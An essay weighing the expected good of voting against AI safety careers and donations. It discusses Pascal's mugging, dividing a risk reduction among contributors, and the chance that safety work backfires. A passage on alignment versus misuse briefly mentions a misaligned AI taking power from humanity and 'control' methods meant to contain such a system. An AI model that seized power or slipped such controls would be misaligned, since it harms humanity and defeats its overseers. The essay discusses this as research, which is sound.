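Whether voting does more good than working and donating the pay depends on where the voter lives and what she earns. Suppose that the better president is worth $1,000 to each of 330 million Americans, and that a swing-state voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of changing who wins. Her vote is worth $33,000, or $16,500 if she is 75 percent likely to be right about who is better. Suppose also, as 80,000 Hours does, that a very good charity turns each dollar into $100 of benefit. Somebody who earns $100 an hour can then match the $16,500 by donating the pay from about an hour and forty minutes of work. At $25 an hour, it takes more than six and a half hours. An informed swing-state voter on an ordinary wage therefore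 does more good by making a short trip to the polls, but a high earner who would first have to read for several hours would do more good by working and donating.

Brennan makes a much stronger claim in *Your Vote Almost Certainly Won't Matter*, an op-ed on Georgetown University's website. He advises people to work on Election Day and give their earnings to a charity recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, and says they will do "thousands of times more good than any voter". On the figures above, donating eight hours' earnings at $25 an hour produces $20,000 of benefit, only slightly more than the swing-state vote. Brennan's claim would hold in a swing state only if the voter's judgment were barely better than a coin toss.

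In a safe state, donating an hour's pay easily does more good than voting. *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote* (Brennan and Freiman, 2025) gives the example of a worker in Washington, DC, where the chance of a decisive vote in 2020 was 1 in 240 trillion. With the same benefit of $1,000 per person, her vote is worth about a seventh of a cent, while she could earn $100 in the hour it takes to vote and donate it. Defenders of voting sometimes say that a vote also sets an example for others. Freiman doubts that ordinary people have much influence of this kind, because if they did, Reebok would pay philosophy professors to wear its shoes.

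Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, compares voting to helping build a fence around a lake in which hundreds of children are drowning. A volunteer could instead save several of them as a lifeguard. The fence has either more than enough builders or far too few, so one more makes no difference, and she should be a lifeguard. But a voter in a close race doesn't know that her vote will make no difference. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the fence needed exactly one more builder, and the finished fence would save 5,000 children, joining the builders would save five children on average, which could be as many as she would save as a lifeguard.

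The political theorist Julia Maskivker argues that citizens should both vote and help in other ways, because voting is an easy contribution to something as valuable as good government. Brennan and Freiman (2021), in *Must Good Samaritans Vote?*, answer that a person who would vote and do one other good act could instead skip voting and do two such acts. This is a good answer if the second act does more good than the vote and the person would actually do it.

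Voting is often not the best use of a person's time. Doug gave Chappell the example of a cook whose shift ends at six, an hour before the polls close. The cook can work overtime and donate the pay, work overtime and spend the pay on a night out, vote, or go home and watch television. Chappell agreed that voting isn't always worth the time, but said that for most people the alternative to voting is not an extra gift to charity. Barnett also concedes that a rational choice has to beat every alternative, but thinks that voting and abstaining are the main options many people consider.

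Freiman argues that whatever time people set aside for helping others should go where it does the most good, though he takes no position on how much time that should be. This is a serious objection to voting for someone who would give up an hour of work whose wages she donates, or for a surgeon who would have to miss an operation. It has much less force for a retired swing-state voter who already follows politics and would otherwise spend the hour watching television. She could do more good by finding paid work and donating the wages, but if she isn't going to do that, voting is still better than staying at home. Brennan and Freiman accept that the opportunity costs of voting "are not always high".

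## The case for reasoning about AI safety work in the same way

A swing-state voter who votes to benefit others acts on a chance of about 1 in 10 million of casting the decisive vote. Her critics question her judgment and her use of time, but few object to her acting on so small a chance. People who give their careers or money to preventing an AI catastrophe often face that objection, usually as the charge that they have fallen for a Pascal's mugging. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, asked why anyone should treat the two cases differently.

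### Campaigns, aircraft and asteroids

Wiblin put the chance that a volunteer swings a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Later figures from 80,000 Hours make that range plausible. In experiments, a volunteer needed a few hours to win one extra vote, and in a swing state one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. A volunteer would therefore need to win one extra vote to reach the bottom of the range and a hundred to reach the top, which might take several hundred hours. 80,000 Hours warns that volunteers probably achieve less than this in a big election, where campaigns already contact the same voters repeatedly.

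Wiblin had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. People who object that the candidates are too similar, or that the chance is smaller than he supposed, are disagreeing about the numbers. He guessed that a talented person who devoted her life to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance of success one or two orders of magnitude below the campaigner's, or between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. The payoff would be many orders of magnitude larger, so the expected benefit would be larger too. Wiblin saw no point between the two cases at which people should stop trusting expected value. He thought any fixed cutoff would give odd advice, such as telling one person to refuse a gamble that a group of 100 should take.

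Wiblin gave no evidence for his guess about the talented person, and asked readers to grant it to keep the post short. The value of her work depends heavily on where in his range her chance falls. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in a million chance of saving them all is worth 8,000 expected lives, and a 1 in a billion chance is worth eight. At the $4,000 per life that Freiman used, a donor could save eight people by giving $800 a year for 40 years. At the bottom of Wiblin's range, a whole career does no more for people alive today than those modest donations, so the case for it has to rest on future generations.

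*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2022) adds examples from ordinary safety work. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airlines still fly planes with more than one engine, train pilots in simulators for a failure just after take-off, and have them plan for one in a briefing before each flight. Engine failures cause a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Skipping one briefing would almost certainly not cause a crash, but most people admire pilots who don't skip it. Civil engineers face similar odds, since a careless inspection rarely causes a collapse.

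Asteroid defence deals with a disaster that is itself very unlikely. Lewis puts the chance of a "planet killer" hitting the Earth at about 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million per century. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) reports that by 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on the Spaceguard Survey and tracked more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Lewis expects most people to be glad that somebody is looking for these asteroids.

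He also used voting to test the idea that people should ignore chances of 1 in a million. The chance of casting the decisive vote is roughly K/n, where n is the size of the electorate and K is between 1 and 10. If people ignored such chances, nobody in an electorate of more than 10 million could justify voting by its effect on the result, and people would have to give up on petitions and protests for the same reason. Lewis concludes that a chance of 1 in a million or better should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging, though he allows that something different may apply at 1 in 10⁶⁰. Even when the chance is large enough to take seriously, the expected benefit still has to justify the effort. A chance that easily justifies spending minutes on a pre-flight briefing may not justify spending decades on a career.

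### The coin at the end of time

The small probability in Lewis's asteroid example is the baseline risk, while in the examples of the pilot's briefing and the vote it is the difference that one contribution makes. Lewis wrote that worries about Pascal's mugging are unlikely to apply to attempts to reduce a baseline risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that a high baseline risk (the "p(doom)" of the title) doesn't answer the worry, because what matters is the chance that one's own action averts the catastrophe.

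Thornley makes the point with a story. At the end of time, God will flip a coin, and everybody will go to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a "bajillion" chance that he can do it, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50 percent.

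His answer is obviously no reason to hand over the wallet. If he is telling the truth, the offer is still a good one, because the coin would have landed heads half the time anyway and paying him saves an expected five people from hell. But the chance that he is telling the truth is absurdly small, and the coin's 50 percent has no bearing on it.

Thornley thinks that an ordinary reader's chance of averting AI catastrophe is high enough that AI safety work is not a Pascal's mugging. His reasons are that the outcome is still open and that the reader is at most about four steps removed from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so she can influence them through other people.

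This separates her from the man in the alley because it describes a way for her action to work, but it doesn't show how likely it is to work. If each person in a chain of four had a 1 in 10 chance of changing the next one's mind, the message would get through once in 10,000 attempts. At 1 in 100 per step, that falls to once in 100 million. The president or executive at the end of the chain must then do something that prevents a catastrophe, which lowers the chance further.

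### When baseline risk is the right number

Many people answer the charge by citing the baseline risk. For example, the blog essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports what people who work in AI safety said when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and occasionally 99. Nobody gave a figure like 1 in a sextillion and then appealed to the size of the future. The essay's own estimate was about 1 percent, roughly the share of people with red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

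A reader who works in AI safety replied with Thornley's point that the risk may be far from tiny even though a typical person's influence on it is tiny. The reply is correct, but the essay mainly argues for making it illegal to deploy an advanced AI that nobody has verified to be aligned. It compares waiting for certainty about AI to waiting for certainty about climate change.

A high baseline risk is a much better reason for a government to act than for an individual. It makes acting worthwhile only if whoever acts can lower the risk by a fair amount. That is doubtful for one person picked at random, but far more plausible for the United States government, which can pass laws, fund research on a large scale and negotiate with other countries.

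Economists who ask what society should spend therefore start from the baseline risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, uses American policymakers' value of roughly $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per head, or about 5 percent of GDP a year for two decades. Spending the full $100,000 is worthwhile only if it removes the whole risk. If the best available programme removed a tenth of the risk, the limit would be $10,000.

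Shulman and Thornley make a similar case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if governments give no special weight to the distant future.

A citizen could accept all of this and still wonder whether her own work would make any difference. To answer her, we have to divide the total reduction in risk among the people who contribute to it.

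### Dividing the reduction

Suppose that m people work on preventing an AI catastrophe, and that together they lower its probability by D. The average share is then

D / m

One way to see why is to imagine them joining one at a time. Each person lowers the risk by some amount, which may be zero for many, and the m amounts add up to D. This holds whether the field succeeds through thousands of small improvements or because one researcher has the crucial idea. In the second case, if nobody can tell beforehand who that researcher will be, D/m is each person's chance of making the contribution without which the catastrophe would have happened.

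If 10,000 people lower the risk by one percentage point, each person's average share of the reduction is 0.01 / 10,000, or 1 in a million. That is at the top of Wiblin's range and exactly on Lewis's line. The forum post *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* calls a reduction of this size a microdoom. With eight billion people alive today, it amounts to 8,000 expected lives saved per person working on the problem. At $5,000 per life, a donor would need to give $40 million to the best global health charities to save as many.

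The reduction of one percentage point is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. If the 10,000 people lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, each person's share would be 80 lives. The forum post concludes that every extra career averts at least one microdoom, but that conclusion depends on the assumption, made in all its models, that the field can lower the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points.

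The formula looks like the one for elections, but it behaves differently as the number of participants grows. Writing b for the average benefit to each of the N people an election affects, and S for the number of lives at stake in a catastrophe, the two expected values are

one vote: (K / n) × N × b = K × b × (N / n)

one average share: (D / m) × S

Edlin and colleagues showed that the number of voters cancels in an election, because N/n hardly changes with the size of the electorate. A catastrophe threatens eight billion people whether a thousand or a million others are trying to prevent it, so S doesn't grow with m, and m doesn't cancel.

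The table compares the two. The vote columns use the example from Edlin and colleagues, with K at 8.3, three people affected per voter and a benefit of $10 each. The other columns keep D at one percentage point.

| People taking part | Chance that one vote changes the winner | Value of one vote to others | Average share of the risk reduction | Expected lives per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,200 | $250 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
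| 1 million | 1 in 120,000 | $250 | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 100 million | 1 in 12 million | $250 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |

If all eight billion people took part, each share would be worth a hundredth of a life. That equals the average benefit to one person, whose risk of dying in the catastrophe falls by one percentage point. The one-in-n baseline gives the same result for elections, where everyone affected could in principle be a voter. AI safety work looks so valuable in the first row because a small group acts on behalf of a very large one.

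Few people work full-time on AI safety. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) counted about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. A similar count in 2022 found 400. The technical group has been growing by about 21 percent a year and the other by about 30 percent. At those rates, the total would reach almost 1,400 by the autumn of 2026.

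McAleese estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work, and says the count may miss people at AI companies who work on safety only part of the time. One reader noticed that McAleese keeps revising the figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true current number may be 50 to 100 percent higher than the count. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at a few thousand. If their combined work lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, each person's average share would be about 9 in a million with 1,100 people and 3 in a million with 3,000.

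Money can be divided in the same way. Greaves and MacAskill make what they consider very cautious assumptions: the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century is 0.1 percent, and $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1 percent of that risk. The $1 billion then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and a $10,000 donation lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. They point out that organisations working on these risks accept gifts of any size.

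A $10,000 donation that reduces the chance of AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion would save an expected 0.8 lives among people alive today, while the same money would save two through a health charity at $5,000 per life. Greaves and MacAskill still favour the AI donation because they also count future people, 10¹⁴ of them on their lowest estimate. They cite one survey of AI researchers in which the median answer for the chance of catastrophe was 5 percent. If that is right, the donation would save an expected 40 present lives, more than the health charity would, even without counting future people.

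### What one more person adds

Somebody deciding whether to join needs to know the marginal effect, which is the difference that one more person makes given everyone already at work. Writing D(m) for the reduction that m people achieve, it is

D(m + 1) − D(m)

The average share can be a poor guide to this, as it can in elections. If voters switched from Y to X one at a time until X had every vote, X's chance of winning would rise from 0 to 1, so the average switch would add 1/n. In a real election, the next switch adds about f(0.5)/n, where f(0.5) is the height of the forecast curve at 50 percent. That may be ten times the average in a close race and almost zero in a safe seat.

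In AI safety, the usual reason for a smaller marginal effect is diminishing returns. Greaves and MacAskill expect them because sensible funders pay for the best projects first, and because researchers have observed diminishing returns in many other fields. Increasing returns are also possible, for instance if a project achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size, but Greaves and MacAskill think they are less likely.

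The forum post on microdooms shows how large the gap can be. It assumes that 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce. With 350 people in the field, one more career then lowers the risk by 49 in a million. A curve that gives this figure is

D(m) = 20% × ln(m) / ln(100,000)

On that curve, the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, or an average of 290 in a million each. The next person lowers it by a sixth of that average, which is still much more than the average of 6 in a million for the people who would take the field from 350 to 10,000.

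The field has grown since the post appeared. With 1,100 people, the same curve gives the next career a 16 in a million chance of averting catastrophe, or 128,000 expected lives saved. With 3,000 people, the chance is about 6 in a million, or about 46,000 expected lives. Those are still large numbers of lives, but they depend on the assumption that the total effort can lower the risk by 20 percentage points.

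Another reason is that somebody else might have done the work. If a researcher takes a job that an almost equally good candidate would have filled, her marginal effect is the difference in how well the two would do it, plus the value of the other candidate's less effective work elsewhere. A reader of the forum post similarly pointed out that research results are worth less if another team would have found them a little later.

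People also differ far more in what they contribute than voters do. In one of the forum post's models, a tenth of the workforce accounts for nine-tenths of the impact. If 350 people lower the risk by 10 percentage points, the average contribution is 286 in a million, but the median is only 31 in a million. Someone who doesn't know how good she will be at the work can reasonably use the average for everyone who might be in her place. After a few years of ordinary results, she should use a figure nearer the median.

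### A vote that lowers the risk of nuclear war

A vote can itself be a way to prevent a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours valued a swing-state vote at about $25,000 for its effect on the risk of nuclear war. In its example, the voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of changing who wins, and changing the winner lowers the risk of war by 1 in 1,000. Her chance of preventing a nuclear war is therefore 1 in 10 billion, the same as the cautious figure for a $10,000 donation to AI safety.

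The example also supports Thornley's point about baseline risk. If the chance of war were 50 percent under one president and 50.1 percent under the other, the vote would be worth as much as before, because the difference would still be 1 in 1,000.

A war that killed 80 percent of Americans would kill about 264 million people, so the vote saves an expected 0.026 lives. As 80,000 Hours notes, this leaves out people overseas and future generations. In the illustration with 10,000 people, each person's work saves an average of 8,000 expected lives over a career. Forty years of full-time work is about 80,000 hours, so each hour saves an expected tenth of a life. If voting takes an hour, an hour of AI safety work does about four times as much good as the vote. They would do equal good if the 10,000 people lowered the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point instead of one.

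## The case that AI safety work is unlike voting

Critics reject the comparison with voting partly because nobody has measured whether 10,000 people working on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, a quarter of a point or not at all. They also doubt that contributions to safety add up as votes do, that all contributions reduce the risk, and that a chance of success large enough to justify an hour's effort also justifies a career.

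### No record of averted catastrophes

Forecasters can check an estimate of the chance of a decisive vote against past elections. A single vote has almost never decided a large election, but many have been close, and past results show how often the count lands near 50 percent. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that estimates of the baseline risk rely on theory, expert judgment and reasoning about events that have never happened, with no standard method for making them.

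Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares AI researchers' and language models' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The 1,321 researchers, surveyed in 2023, gave a median of 5 percent, but the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The models' closer agreement adds little evidence, because they probably reproduce an average of what people have written.

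These figures concern only the baseline risk. The effect of one person's work is even harder to estimate, as Hazem (2026), a student choosing a career, found in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* Hazem assumed that each doubling of total research effort removes 5 percent of the risk. The whole field might lower the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on that assumption.

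Hazem also used a 0.75 percent chance of catastrophe, which he attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25 percent. Hazem's result is roughly proportional to the risk, so this correction alone would multiply it by about 33. An election forecaster would soon discover an error of that size.

A reader of Lewis's post on small probabilities made the same complaint about his examples. Aviation, elections and asteroids have base rates and many trials, but an estimate for a year of AI safety research might multiply five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were off by that much in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 100,000. Even if the errors were independent and partly cancelled, the product could easily be off by a factor of 100.

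In the same discussion, Chappell accepted that a chance of 1 in a million or better is too large to count as a Pascal's mugging. He suggested that a much smaller chance doesn't count as one either if good evidence supports it. He would take a 1 in a trillion chance at face value if it came from good astronomical data, but would heavily discount a tiny probability that somebody had more or less made up. Lewis agreed that weak evidence calls for a discount, perhaps of several orders of magnitude, but thought people should then use the discounted figure like any other.

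Weak evidence widens the range of plausible answers, which can raise the expected value. Suppose a researcher thinks her chance of averting a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million. Her overall chance is the average of the two, about 1 in 20,000, because the lower figure adds almost nothing. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how likely she thinks the higher figure is. If she gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, her overall chance falls to about 1 in 9 million.

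The philosopher David Thorstad objects to taking such figures seriously without an argument for them. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he criticises people who defend a doubtful claim about the long-term future by giving it a modest probability, such as 1 percent, and multiplying by enormous stakes. Anyone can invent a claim with enormous stakes, such as that a future tyrant will tie everybody up and make them listen to endless Christmas carols. Thorstad would give that a probability far below 1 percent, and he thinks other strong claims about the future also deserve very low probabilities until somebody supplies evidence. Repeating the move also makes the whole case much less probable. If a case needs five independent claims, each with a 1 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 10 billion.

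Chappell replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default. Chappell also thinks that refusing to estimate a probability amounts to treating it as zero, and that a rough positive estimate can be clearly better.

Thorstad (2023) also argues, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that common calculations overstate the value of preventing a catastrophe, partly because they ignore the other dangers humanity would still face. If those dangers carried a 20 percent chance of extinction every century, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries after escaping an AI catastrophe. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that nobody should be certain of such a model, and that even a small chance of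 the risk falling almost to zero makes the expected future very long.

That answer again depends on how much weight to give an optimistic possibility. But the figure of 8,000 expected lives saved by a 1 in a million reduction in risk counts only people alive today, so Thorstad's correction doesn't change it. The correction matters much more to someone whose chance of making a difference is so small that the case for her work depends on future generations.

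The lack of measurement makes the estimated chance of averting a catastrophe very uncertain, and lower for anyone who starts out sceptical, but it doesn't defeat the argument. Some decisions may not need a precise estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking which interventions would work across a range of plausible conditions.

### Contributions that differ in kind

Every vote in an election counts the same, and everyone knows how many a candidate needs to win. In AI safety, researchers, lobbyists and donors contribute different things, two research teams may find the same result, and nobody can say how much work is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

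The chance that extra safety work will be decisive can be estimated without knowing exactly how much work is needed. Suppose that humanity avoids catastrophe if total effort reaches a threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 50,000 and 150,000 years of one person's work. If the field is on course for a total within that range, one more year of work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the threshold. The same reasoning applies to an election with recounts, where nobody knows exactly which margin will survive in court. If the total will end up far below 50,000 years, one more year achieves nothing, like one more vote in a safe seat.

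Differences in quality and duplicated work lower the number for many people. Hazem assumed that a new graduate produces 0.3 times as much as the average researcher, based on data from Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers accounted for 15 percent of the output. He also guessed that only 30 percent of a new graduate's contribution is additional, since somebody else might have taken the job. Together, these assumptions make a new graduate's first year worth 9 percent of an average researcher's year.

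The value of a contribution also depends on what other people have already done. In Lewis's aviation example, designers, mechanics and pilots each provide a safeguard, and a crash usually requires several to fail at once. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000. An engineer who halves the failure rate of one of them lowers the overall risk by 1 in 2,000. If hers were the only safeguard, the same improvement would lower the risk by 1 in 20. A vote's value also depends on other voters, but forecasters can use polls to estimate how close the result will be to a tie.

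A few AI companies and governments make many of the important decisions, which may be the biggest difference from voting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of a company that doubles its pace of development. The company replaces each generation of AI systems after half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to use those systems in their work. Competition also encourages companies to move staff and computing power from safety to making their systems more capable. One company's decision can thus undo part of what hundreds of people outside it achieve.

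Small efforts may therefore have no effect, just as most votes make no difference. A company can ignore outside research, or fill the same number of safety jobs whoever applies. But one well-timed finding could change a decision that affects everyone. Suppose a researcher's work has a 1 percent chance of leading a company to adopt a safeguard that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, and otherwise has no effect. The expected reduction in risk is 1 in a million, the same as in the earlier illustration.

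However, a citizen who can vote in an election has no seat on the board of an AI company, so her influence depends on whom she can reach and whether they listen. One reader told Thornley that policymakers are fairly easy to meet and often already suspicious of big technology companies, which would improve ordinary people's chances of having influence. Even so, because only a few people make the decisions, the chance of averting a catastrophe is higher for those with access to them and probably lower for most others.

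### Work that raises the risk

A vote for a candidate helps that candidate even if the voter is wrong about who is better, but someone who works on AI safety may want the right outcome and still make it less likely.

In Thornley's story, the stranger in the alley either makes God's coin land heads or does nothing. A reader pointed out that AI safety work is different because a small chance of averting catastrophe comes with a small chance of causing one. The reader thought that most people in the field consider some respected projects harmful, though they disagree about which. Thornley agreed that anyone going into AI safety should count both chances.

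To see how much this matters, suppose that a career changes the risk of catastrophe by 1 in a million, but there is a 40 percent chance that the change is an increase. The expected reduction is then

0.6 × (1 in a million) − 0.4 × (1 in a million) = 0.2 in a million

That is a fifth of the original figure, or 1,600 expected lives instead of 8,000. The same discount applies to a voter who is 60 percent likely to pick the better candidate. This discount assumes that a mistake raises the risk by as much as a success lowers it. The table shows how the expected number of lives saved changes when that assumption is varied.

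| Chance that the work raises the risk | Harm 30% as large as the benefit | Harm as large as the benefit | Harm twice as large as the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,960 | 6,400 | 5,600 |
| 30% | 4,880 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 40% | 3,840 | 1,600 | −1,600 |
| 50% | 2,800 | 0 | −4,000 |

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) built a model that compares charitable projects and allows for such harm. Mo Putera, commenting on Hazem's estimate, reported the model's default values for a small project on AI misalignment. The project has a 96.4 percent chance of making no difference. If it does make a difference, there is a 70 percent chance that it helps, and the harm it might do is 30 percent as large as the benefit. Including the harm at these values reduces the expected benefit by only about an eighth. Putera concluded, more cautiously, that people who particularly want to avoid making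 things worse should find out whether their work is likely to help or harm before they worry about the exact numbers.

Safety work can make things worse by speeding up AI development. Michael Dickens, another of Hazem's commenters, believes that much past safety research did this by making AI easier to sell. He would advise people not to start a career in AI safety until they can explain why earlier work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. Yudkowsky went further and argued that even worthless research does harm because it distracts people, and that researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope. He thinks people can easily have a large impact but struggle to make it positive.

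Funders face the same problem. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* cites the example of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI millions of dollars in the company's early years. The grant may have raised the risk of extinction by helping to build a company whose later direction the foundation did not control.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers or users want, can also be dangerous when it succeeds. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider a future AI that surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. A misaligned AI of this kind may take power from humanity, but the few people who control an aligned one may use it to take power themselves, which they could not reliably do with a system that did not do what they wanted. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the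 risk of catastrophic misuse. They think other work can avoid this trade-off, especially good governance and "control" methods, which aim to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) contains a similar warning but does not call for an end to alignment research. Poorly aligned systems already harm people, and the harm could grow as AI systems act with less human oversight. The two papers give people reasons to choose their projects carefully, but they do not show that safety work as a whole raises the risk.

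Experts disagree about speeding up AI as well. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* on jobs that advance AI capabilities, one expert thought effective altruists generally worry too much about it. A person with no view of her own could lower her confidence towards 50 percent because of such disagreement, which shrinks the expected benefit towards zero.

An estimate of one person's effect can count the chance of backfiring twice. If 10,000 people together lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, net of the harm done by those whose work backfires, then the average reduction of 1 in a million per person already includes that harm. A person should subtract the chance of harm only if her starting figure assumed that all safety work helps.

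Some critics think the arguments on each side are so balanced that the calculation becomes useless. The programmer Bram Cohen says in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety* that one could just as plausibly claim that AI will bring utopia and that people should build it as soon as possible. A reader of Lewis's post proposed ignoring any argument that supports the opposite action equally well. Under this test, Pascal has no reason to pay the mugger, because somebody else might secretly reward him for refusing. The reader thought AI safety would fail the test if human-level AI were extremely unlikely for the next 200 years, since work done so early could easily do harm. The test is a much weaker objection to research on existing systems, because experiments can give some evidence about which methods work.

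*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* goes beyond the chance of a mistake and questions whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of helping humanity survive. Humanity might, for example, spread factory farming to other planets. One reader noticed that the post moved between two views. The first is that safety work has a slightly better than even chance of doing good, which is still a small reason to support it if the good and harm are of equal size. The second is that we cannot tell whether the chance is above or below even, which leaves no reason to support it. The writer leaned towards the second view but conceded that it might rule out almost any attempt to do good, since even helping a child who has fallen off a skateboard could have terrible effects decades later. It would also rule out voting to benefit others, so it does little to distinguish AI safety work from voting.

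For most people, the risk of doing harm lowers the expected value of safety work, perhaps by a lot. The argument for a particular project fails if its expected harm is at least as large as its expected benefit.

### An hour or a career

Voting takes about an hour, while a career takes about 80,000 hours. One reader asked Thornley how large the chance of averting catastrophe should be before someone devotes a career to it. The reader pointed out that people usually respond to very unlikely dangers with small precautions, such as seatbelts and insurance.

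The answer depends on what she would do otherwise. Most people have to work anyway, so by choosing a safety career she gives up the good she would have done in another job, plus any pay or satisfaction she loses by switching. If she would otherwise donate $10,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000, her donations would save 80 lives. To match that, counting only people alive today, her safety work would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100 million.

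If the chance is 1 in a million, the career saves 8,000 expected lives, many more than the donations would. A 40 percent chance of pushing the wrong way cuts this to 1,600. If only 30 percent of her contribution is additional, 480 remain. If the field also has only a tenth of the assumed effect, the total falls to 48, fewer than the donations would save. No single one of these doubts would have changed the result. Thorstad uses the same approach against arguments for improving the long-term future, and calls it "shedding zeroes".

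A voter who has misjudged the odds loses an hour, while a researcher may lose years. The researcher can leave if the evidence turns against her work, but *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* notes that specialised skills, contacts and reputation make leaving harder. It suggests that people who are unsure earn money and donate it, partly because a donor can change where the money goes at any time.

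Hazem calculated that a new safety researcher does as much good as a donor who gives about $5 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities. A donor to AI safety is a fairer comparison, and one commenter pointed out that, on the same assumptions, such a donor could do as much good with a much smaller gift. Someone with high earnings might therefore contribute more by funding another researcher than by becoming one.

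Because a career in AI safety takes much more time than voting, it needs a higher chance of averting a catastrophe to be justified, though its length doesn't reduce that chance. This difference matters only to people considering a career. Somebody who spends an hour writing to a legislator about an AI bill gives up no more than a voter does, though she still has to judge whether the bill would help and whether the legislator will listen.

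## Estimates of the chance from forecasts and past elections

Much of the case for voting in a swing state depends on a chance of about 1 in 10 million of casting the decisive vote. No American presidential election has ever come down to one vote, so nobody can get this figure by counting past cases. Gelman, King and Boscardin treated the problem as an extreme case of estimating the probability of something that has never occurred. They used evidence from related events that do occur, such as elections that end within a few hundred votes of a tie and measurable errors in forecasts.

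### Counting near-ties

In an election with 100,000 voters, nobody has reason to think beforehand that a tie is much more or less likely than a lead of exactly 10 votes or exactly 200. The chance of a tie is therefore roughly the chance that the result falls in a narrow range around a tie, divided by the number of possible results in that range. Gelman, King and Boscardin applied this method to 20,597 elections for the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992.

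| Winning margin | Elections | Elections divided by the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 votes | 6 | 0.60 |
| Under 100 votes | 49 | 0.49 |
| Under 500 votes | 293 | 0.59 |
| Under 1,000 votes | 585 | 0.59 |

The last column barely changes even though the widest margin is a hundred times the narrowest, which suggests that all results close to a tie are about equally likely. Gelman, King and Boscardin used 0.5 as a round figure. Dividing it by 20,597 elections gives a chance of about 1 in 41,000 that a vote in a randomly chosen House race makes or breaks a tie. Gelman, Silver and Edlin suggest dividing by twice the margin, which halves the chance, as the coin toss does for someone choosing between voting and staying at home.

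The chance is higher in a close House race than in most, which are not close. But Gelman, King and Boscardin found it hard to imagine a forecast with a standard error below 2 percent of the vote. With an error at least that large and a typical 200,000 voters, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000, even in a perfectly balanced race.

In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter (2001) counted elections that ended in a tie or a one-vote win. Among 16,577 contested House elections from 1898 to 1992, they found one with an official margin of a single vote, in New York's 36th district in 1910, where the Democrat won by 20,685 to 20,684. The near-ties in the table suggest that just under one House race in that period would end in a tie or a one-vote win, so the two methods agree as far as a single case can show. Mulligan and Hunter also found two ties and seven one-vote wins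 among 40,036 state legislative elections between 1968 and 1989.

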